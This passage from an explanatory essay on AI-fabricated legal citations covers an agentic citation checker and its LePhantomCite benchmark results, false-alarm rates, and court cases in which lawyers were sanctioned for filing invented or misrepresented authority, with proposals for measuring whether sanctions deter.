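3. It retrieves the decision and searches for the quotation.
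4. It reads the relevant passage and judges whether the decision supports the claim.

The first three steps are mostly matters of matching text. The fourth requires legal judgment, and a language model has to do it.

Liu and colleagues built such a checker as an agent, in which a language model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. It keeps a running list of the citations, quotations and claims in an excerpt and marks each one correct, hallucinated or pending. It can search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and search within them, using up to 30 steps per excerpt.

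One of their examples is a brief that quotes two phrases from pages 608 and 609 of a Supreme Court decision, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. The agent first searched CourtListener for page 608 and found nothing. It then tried page 599, where the decision begins, and found the decision. The text contained both phrases, but CourtListener's copy has no page numbers, so the agent could not confirm that they were on the pages cited. It left that point pending instead of calling it an error.

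### The LePhantomCite results

To measure how well this works, Liu and colleagues assembled LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 of them from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They planted errors in half of these by inventing citations, swapping case names, changing page numbers, replacing a word or two in quotations, or misstating what a case had decided. The other 300 texts are descriptions of real decisions written by language models. The researchers checked these by hand against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

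They tested the checkers on 390 of the texts. The table gives recall, the share of errors a checker found, for their agent with each of two models and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8.

| Type of error | Agent with GPT-5 | Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
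| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was only 40.8%. Claude Code missed more errors but had a precision of 76.1%. Liu and colleagues combine precision with recall, the share of errors found, in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Claude Code had the best score, 68.8%, and GPT-5 had 55.0%. Without the search tools, GPT-5's recall fell to 58.2%.

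The perfect scores for non-existent citations slightly overstate how well the same checks would work on real fabrications, because Liu and colleagues made those citations by inventing series of law reports. A chatbot usually names a real series, and the volume and page may belong to another case, so its inventions can be harder to recognise. The texts were also short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief they collected has more than 1,000. The GPT-5 agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of the texts, which caused over a third of the misses they examined. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

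The agent also found more than ten errors that human lawyers had made years earlier. One brief quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". Another had a wrong digit in a volume number. A lawyer would be glad to learn of such slips before filing, but a court that screened every brief would have to separate them from fabrications.

### False alarms

Gaps in the free databases cause some of the mistaken flags. The test texts included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Claude Code flagged about 11%, because it often searched for the decision itself when a search by citation number failed.

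These errors would matter more in practice than in the test, because about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, a far larger share than a court would see. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 30 citations each, 1% of the citations are invented, and a tenth of the real ones are missing from the free database. The briefs would then contain 300 invented citations and 2,970 real ones that the program cannot easily find.

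| Checker | Invented citations caught | Real citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | about 1,960 | 13% |
| Agent with GPT-5 | 300 | about 740 | 29% |
| Claude Code | about 280 | about 330 | 46% |

On these assumptions, most citations flagged as invented would be real, even with the most careful checker. A court could reasonably ask the lawyer for a copy of a flagged case, but it could not fairly reject the brief because of the flag, especially on the last day before a deadline. Westlaw or Lexis could run a checker with far fewer false alarms, because their collections are more complete.

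Checkers can also accept a fake citation as real. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 could not find a real 2006 decision in CourtListener, but accepted it because a federal court document on the web cited it. That method is risky because rulings that punish lawyers for fake citations now contain hundreds of them, and a careless program could take one of those rulings as proof that a fake case exists. The UNC Law Library says Westlaw and Lexis put warnings on such rulings and remove the links from the fake citations. Both have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation.

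### Where the check would take place

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings for false citations at or shortly before submission. They do not name a court that already does this. The closest example they give is AI tools that Stanford and Los Angeles County developed to look for defects in requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when the other side never responds.

The effect on lawyers would depend on who sees the result. If the judge sees it, the program mainly makes punishment more certain. By the earlier calculation, fines of the usual size would be worth avoiding if punishment were nearly certain.

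Letting the lawyer see the results of the court's program first and correct the brief saves the most work, because the judge never has to deal with the fabrication and nobody needs to be punished. But it also gives lawyers less reason to check citations themselves, because the program will do it free. A lawyer might file an unread AI draft, delete whatever the program flagged, and assume the rest was sound.

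### Errors that a checker would miss

A program that only confirmed that cases exist would miss misrepresented authority, which appears in about two-fifths of the matters in Charlotin's database. As lawyers and courts get better at removing invented cases, misrepresentations will probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors, as Elrod has already observed.

In *Fletcher*, 15 of the 16 invented quotations were attributed to real decisions and the other to the opponent's brief. A program that only looked up the citations would have missed those 15. One that also searched the decisions for the quotations should have caught most or all of them, and GPT-5's 95% recall for misquotations suggests that such a check is feasible.

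Checking the legal claims is harder. Demir tested specialized models built for narrow questions like this, which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They cost well under a dollar per thousand questions, so a court could run them on every citation. When the correct description of a case was not among the options, the most cautious specialized model, Jev, still chose a wrong description 30% of the time, compared with 38% for the best ordinary language model. Accepting the ordinary model's answer only when one of the specialized models agreed halved its wrong citations.

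But Jev also rejected all the options in 26% of the questions that included the right description. At that rate, a brief with 25 accurate citations would produce six or seven false alarms. A real checker should do better because it would have the text of the cited decision, which Demir's models did not. Even then, lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means. The Texas court says its proposed rule on fabricated holdings is not meant to govern disputes about interpretation, and a program would also have to avoid flagging them.

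Some misrepresentations are clear-cut. The *Fletcher* brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision that reversed sanctions against a lawyer, but the court in *Lewis* had upheld them. A simple lookup would not have caught the error, because the case exists.

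## Evidence that separates the explanations

Automatic checks could catch an invented case whatever the lawyer's reason for filing it, but whether penalties can work depends on that reason. Each explanation implies different behavior by lawyers.

| | If penalties are too light or rare | If lawyers don't see the risk | If checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers already sanctioned | Reoffend if the penalty was small or a second one seems unlikely | Stop, because they now know | Reoffend when time is short |
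| Trained lawyers at large firms | Offend if they expect nobody to notice | Rarely offend | Offend on urgent work |
| Lawyers told of an error | Hide it if that looks cheaper than admitting it | Check the whole filing and correct it | Make the quickest correction |

A few cases cannot show which explanation covers the most lawyers, but they can show that an explanation does not cover everyone.

### Lawyers already in trouble

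In *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, a summer 2026 column on legal writing, Garner says a lawyer who has paid a sanction is unlikely to treat checking citations as optional again. But Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, did so within a year of his sanction.

In February 2025 Judge Kai Scott found that Rajan had cited invented cases in two motions (*Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, E.D. Pa. 2025). He had also cited two cases on unrelated points and two that were no longer good law. He told her he had used ChatGPT for the first time and would "never in [his] wildest dreams" have expected it to make up cases, according to LawSites' *My Dear Miss Glory, the Robots Are Not People* (2025). Scott fined him $2,500.

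On February 20, 2026, Rajan filed another brief in the same lawsuit. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, 2026) that he was short of time, had a chatbot write it, and asked a different chatbot whether the citations were accurate. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site on regulatory compliance, reports that the other side noticed six false citations. Rajan asked for a penalty of no more than $950, pointing to more than $73,000 in sanctions he had already paid. Scott fined him $5,000 and ordered him to take a course, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI*.

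Ignorance could explain Rajan's first offence, but the same ignorance can't explain his second. The idea that he weighed the true odds doesn't fit well either, because the judge and opponent who received his brief had both seen him cite fake cases. In the earlier calculation, an unchecked draft had a 30% chance of containing a fabrication. If the judge or opponent were certain to catch it, a $5,000 fine would make the expected cost of not checking $1,500, more than the $900 cost of checking.

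But Rajan seems to have believed that the second chatbot had removed most of the risk. If he put the remaining chance of a fabrication at 5%, the expected cost was only $250 and his shortcut looked reasonable. After his first fine he started checking, but he used the easiest method and trusted the result too much. His case supports both the cost explanation and a narrower version of the ignorance explanation, in which the lawyer knows that AI invents cases but overestimates a particular safeguard.

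### Fletcher v. Experian

People sometimes read *Fletcher* as another case of a lawyer reoffending after a penalty. In that case, the lawyer Shawn Jaffer sued a lender and the credit-reporting agency Experian for a client who said someone had opened a car finance account in his name. The trial judge found that Jaffer had not done "even a minimal investigation" before suing. Jaffer and his firm had to pay about $33,000 of the two companies' legal fees, and they appealed.

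Heather Hersh, the firm's managing attorney, signed the reply brief. Many of its invented quotations concerned the law of sanctions. One, attributed to the Supreme Court, was "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices." The brief also wrongly stated that the lender had never served a formal request for sanctions.

On December 18, 2025, the Fifth Circuit ordered Hersh to explain how she had verified the brief. She replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and asked further questions. She then named six sources. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have misled her. The judges read the summaries on three other free sites and found none of the quotations. The remaining two sources, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. Hersh did not admit using AI until the judges asked directly. She never described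 how she had checked the facts, so the judges concluded that she hadn't checked them. They thought she had probably also used AI to write her answer to the show-cause order.

Hersh's side won the appeal anyway. In January 2026 the judges threw out the $33,000 award, partly because Jaffer had too little opportunity to defend his investigation. They fined Hersh $2,500 the following month. Elrod wrote in a footnote that a federal court had sanctioned Hersh before, in *Powell v. Nelnet*.

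That earlier case did not involve AI. *Powell v. Nelnet, Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, describes a suit in which the plaintiff had her therapist alter his records before they went to the other side. Hersh took over the case afterwards and did not know about the changes, but she filed two motions to block a demand for documents without reading the court's earlier order on those documents. In June 2025 the magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly, but trusted that she had learned "the importance of diligence and candor". He fined nobody, and the parties' settlement ruled out an award of the opponent's fees, which exceeded $50,000. He warned that similar conduct would probably cost the firm at least such an award.

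*Fletcher* therefore cannot show that a penalty for AI errors fails to prevent more of them. It better tests whether a warning makes a lawyer read what she relies on. Soon after the *Powell* order, Hersh swore that her firm had discussed diligence, candor and court rules. About three months later, she filed the *Fletcher* brief without checking it. Supporters of heavier penalties can fairly reply that *Powell* cost her no money, but they would have to explain why her reputation, which made up much of the expected loss in the earlier calculation, did not matter more to her.

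### How common repeat offenders are

Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared more than once in her 114 cases. Four had two cases each, and the fifth, a family-court lawyer named William Panichi, had four within 30 days. Together they account for 12 of the cases, or about 11%. All five practised alone or in small firms.

Courts may identify several bad filings that a lawyer made before being penalised for any of them, so these repeats do not necessarily mean that penalties failed. This is the likelier explanation for Panichi's four cases because they came so close together. Pfefferkorn reports that he has supposedly begun to close his practice. She does not give the dates of the filings, so her sample cannot show how many of the five lawyers reoffended after a sanction.

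Rajan clearly did. Mike Lindell's lead lawyer also received a second fine, though his later error was naming the wrong court. Another lawyer kept filing false citations while Judge Failla was threatening him with sanctions. She wrote that he "was not dissuaded by court orders", as quoted in National Law Review. At a hearing in August 2025, he could not answer her questions about his latest brief, and his account of his legal research reminded her of a Rube Goldberg machine. A larger fine might not have helped, because he did not seem to have a workable way to check a citation.

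Firms can also repeat the error. Gordon Rees, a large American firm, apologised in October 2025 for a bankruptcy filing with non-existent citations and promised a new policy on checking them. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that a federal magistrate judge in California reprimanded the firm in December, and that an opponent accused it of filing more fabricated authority in February 2026. The February claim is only an accusation, and a big firm files so many briefs that a second error by different lawyers is much less surprising than a second error by one person. Still, the firm evidently did not apply its policy to every brief.

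### Trained lawyers at large firms

If ignorance were the whole explanation, firms that train their lawyers about hallucinations would almost never file false citations. But on April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion with at least one false citation in a New York bankruptcy court, on behalf of the liquidators of the Prince group of companies. Lawyers at Boies Schiller, whose own associate missed a false citation in the Amazon case, spotted the errors, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

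Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to the judge in a letter of April 18 and attached a list of dozens of corrections. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the firm tells lawyers in mandatory training to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual requires them to check every AI-generated citation independently. Dietderich wrote that nobody had followed these rules for the motion, and that the firm's ordinary citation check had also missed the errors. The firm then reviewed its other filings in the matter and found clerical mistakes but no more AI errors.

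The firm had an obvious interest in describing its rules as good and the lapse as an exception, but it is hard to argue that it did not know about hallucinations. Someone on the team may not have known that AI wrote parts of the draft, but an ordinary citation check should catch an invented case whether a person or AI wrote it. The urgency of the motion fits the cost explanation, though Wilbur's account of the letter does not mention a lack of time.

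A Delaware case is even harder to attribute to ignorance. Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger and was leading the firm's trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo used the tool to help draft and condense arguments in a dispute over legal fees. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief in January 2026 without checking the authorities himself. The brief contained fabricated quotations and false descriptions of real cases.

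On November 13 Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She did not require him to take a course, because he had already taken several and led training at his firm. She also spared the firm, which would normally share responsibility. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training.

Rollo knew that AI tools invent law. At most, he misjudged how well his colleagues had checked this brief. That is still a failure to see a risk, but more training about AI would not fix it. A penalty might, because a lawyer knows when he has left the checking to someone else and can decide to check the cases himself.

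The $2,500 was small for a lawyer in his position. The judge in *Powell* noted that some American firms charge $3,000 for an hour of a partner's time. Sparing the firm also gives other firms a reason to write policies and run courses, but less reason to make sure that partners follow them.

These two cases show that some lawyers who understand the risk still file false citations, but they are little help in estimating how many offenders understood it. Both drew attention partly because large firms are rare in such cases. Nine-tenths of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had 25 lawyers or fewer, and those lawyers may well have had no training.

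### What lawyers do when someone notices

A lawyer who has made an honest mistake should want to find any other errors once he learns of the first. Rollo's opponents pointed out the false quotations on January 27, 2026. The next day he admitted using AI, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, and filed a corrected brief. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that Rollo had removed quotation marks but kept the false statements of law.

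For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company almost always share its financial interests, but *Perconti* is about using corporate money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. When the opponents objected again, Rollo insisted that the authorities supported his argument and complained that the opponents had not discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations.

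The lawyers in *Couvrette* had made the same kind of correction. It fits well with the explanation that lawyers skip checking because it takes too long, since deleting quotation marks takes seconds and reading the decisions takes hours. It also fits an attempt to hide the problem, which is how Judge Clarke saw it in *Couvrette*. The corrected brief alone can't show which motive the lawyers had.

Other lawyers knew more than they told the court. In a case before the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, a lawyer confirmed in mid-February 2025 that AI had produced the work behind his summaries of eight rulings. He did nothing until the court asked for copies on May 15. He then checked and found that seven summaries were wrong and the eighth ruling did not exist. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake but did not mention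 that his fabricated quotations came from AI. The Justice Department's ethics office found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candor. The Nebraska lawyer in *Prososki* gave a similar excuse. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, he admitted in an affidavit, two days before the court suspended him, that he had used AI.

A lawyer's evasive answers after he is caught are weak evidence of what he knew when he filed. Someone who honestly trusted a chatbot may still lie when his licence is at stake. The Fifth Circuit did not doubt that Hersh first learned of her errors from its order, although it disbelieved most of her other answers. Published cases probably also make evasion look more common than it is, because a judge has little reason to write an opinion when a lawyer notices a false citation and promptly files a proper correction.

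### Whether leniency for candour helps

Judges often say an honest answer would have led to a lighter penalty, as the Fifth Circuit told Hersh and the Ninth Circuit told the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*. *After the Hallucination*, by Legalytics, examined 100 recent American cases involving lawyers to see whether judges act this way. Serious consequences were substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the misconduct. But the gravity of the original error also mattered a great deal, and nearly every error important to the case led to a serious consequence.

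In the Pennsylvania trademark case, a local lawyer signed a New York colleague's brief. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports that Judge Kearney did not fine the local lawyer, who had promptly admitted the error and taken a course. The local lawyer did have to circulate the decision and his new AI policy to a local bar association. His colleague had blamed her schedule, but she was also responsible for the brief, which he had only signed, so candour was not the only difference between them.

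In June 2026, a court decided that neither a reprimand nor a fine would be enough to deter a lawyer named Ginsburg. According to TCPAWorld's *Holy Sanctions* (2026), the court called her account "a contrived attempt to shift the blame to others". It also cited Charlotin's count of cases involving American lawyers, which had risen from 239 in February to 434 in June.

Leniency gives lawyers who are caught a reason to tell the truth, but it also makes filing without checking less risky. In the earlier calculation, the expected cost of not checking was $630, of which $450 came from the chance of a suspension. If a lawyer could count on avoiding suspension by apologising promptly, the expected cost would fall to $180. A lawyer already inclined to take the risk would have even less reason to spend $900 on checking.

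Judges could avoid most of this problem by reserving the largest reductions for lawyers who report an error before anyone else finds it. To qualify, a lawyer would have to go back and check the filing, which is what the courts want. In the Third Circuit case, such a reduction would have given the lawyer a reason to speak up in February instead of May. The Tenth Circuit moved in this direction in July 2026, in *Lichfield v. Kubler*. Garner recounts that the lawyer had filed corrections the day after the judges asked about false citations at a hearing. The court wrote that lawyers should correct such errors "explicitly and without prompting".

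A smaller reduction in sanctions for honesty after the fabrications are discovered still makes sense, because lies waste the court's time. The judges in Hersh's case had to search several websites for summaries that did not exist. But the promise of leniency did not persuade Hersh, Ginsburg or the Nebraska lawyer to be candid at first. They may not have known about it, or may have expected the court to accept their explanations, and no one can count how many other lawyers' explanations have been accepted.

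### Data that could decide between the explanations

Garner points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Researchers could instead take random samples of briefs from different years and count the false citations. If the share of AI-assisted briefs containing a false citation fell from 2% one year to 1% the next, researchers would need about 2,300 AI-assisted briefs from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. If 18% of briefs were AI-assisted, the share Shah and Levy found among complaints in early 2026, they would have to collect about 12,900 briefs from each year. At 30 citations per brief, that is almost 400,000 citations a year, so a program would have to do the first check and people would review what it flagged.

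Research on that scale is possible. Brinsa describes a Stanford study, *Detection Objection*, of 127,518 civil complaints filed between 2020 and 2026 in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. The study examined the spread of AI-assisted text in complaints, so it does not provide an error rate for citations in briefs.

Comparing how often false citations appear in courts before and after a heavy penalty could show whether it deterred other lawyers, but the evidence so far is only anecdotal. Eight months after Judge Manasco removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*, another judge in northern Alabama suspended the lawyer in *Rivera*. One case does not show whether they became rarer there, and the lawyer may have filed his false citations before Manasco's order.

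These comparisons also depend on whether punishment has become tougher. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives American totals that raise some doubt that it has.

| | Cases | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to late July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell by half while the largest penalties rose. People without lawyers made up about 60% of the cases in both years, so a change in who files the false citations does not explain the drop. Courts had probably not yet decided on sanctions in some of the 2026 cases, so the true decline may be smaller. But if punishment did become less likely, the growth in cases is poor evidence that tougher punishment fails to deter. The growth would fit the view that the certainty of punishment deters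 people more than its severity.

To test whether penalties change the lawyers who receive them, researchers could follow everyone whom courts had sanctioned or only warned and count later false citations per brief filed. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so whether a lawyer faces a harsh or lenient judge is partly chance. Comparing lawyers who faced harsh judges with those who faced lenient ones would separate the effect of the penalty from differences among the lawyers themselves. There may be too few cases for this so far. Distinguishing a 10% reoffending rate from a 5% rate would take about 860 lawyers, split evenly between the two groups, and Vaquill found only 587 American entries involving lawyers.

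Official records would make such studies easier. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts proposes that Congress amend 28 U.S.C. § 476, which already requires the courts' Administrative Office to publish reports on judges' work. The office would also report every AI-related sanction and fee award. It already publishes figures on sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, and Roberts says this has not interfered with judges' independence. He hopes the data would show, among other things, whether larger sanctions deter offenders.

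The totals he proposes would not be enough to answer the question. They would show how often federal judges impose each kind of penalty, but not whether the same lawyer had offended before, how many briefs the lawyer had filed since, or what happened in state courts. To measure reoffending, the office would also have to record who each lawyer was, when the lawyer filed the false citation, and whether the judge gave only a warning.
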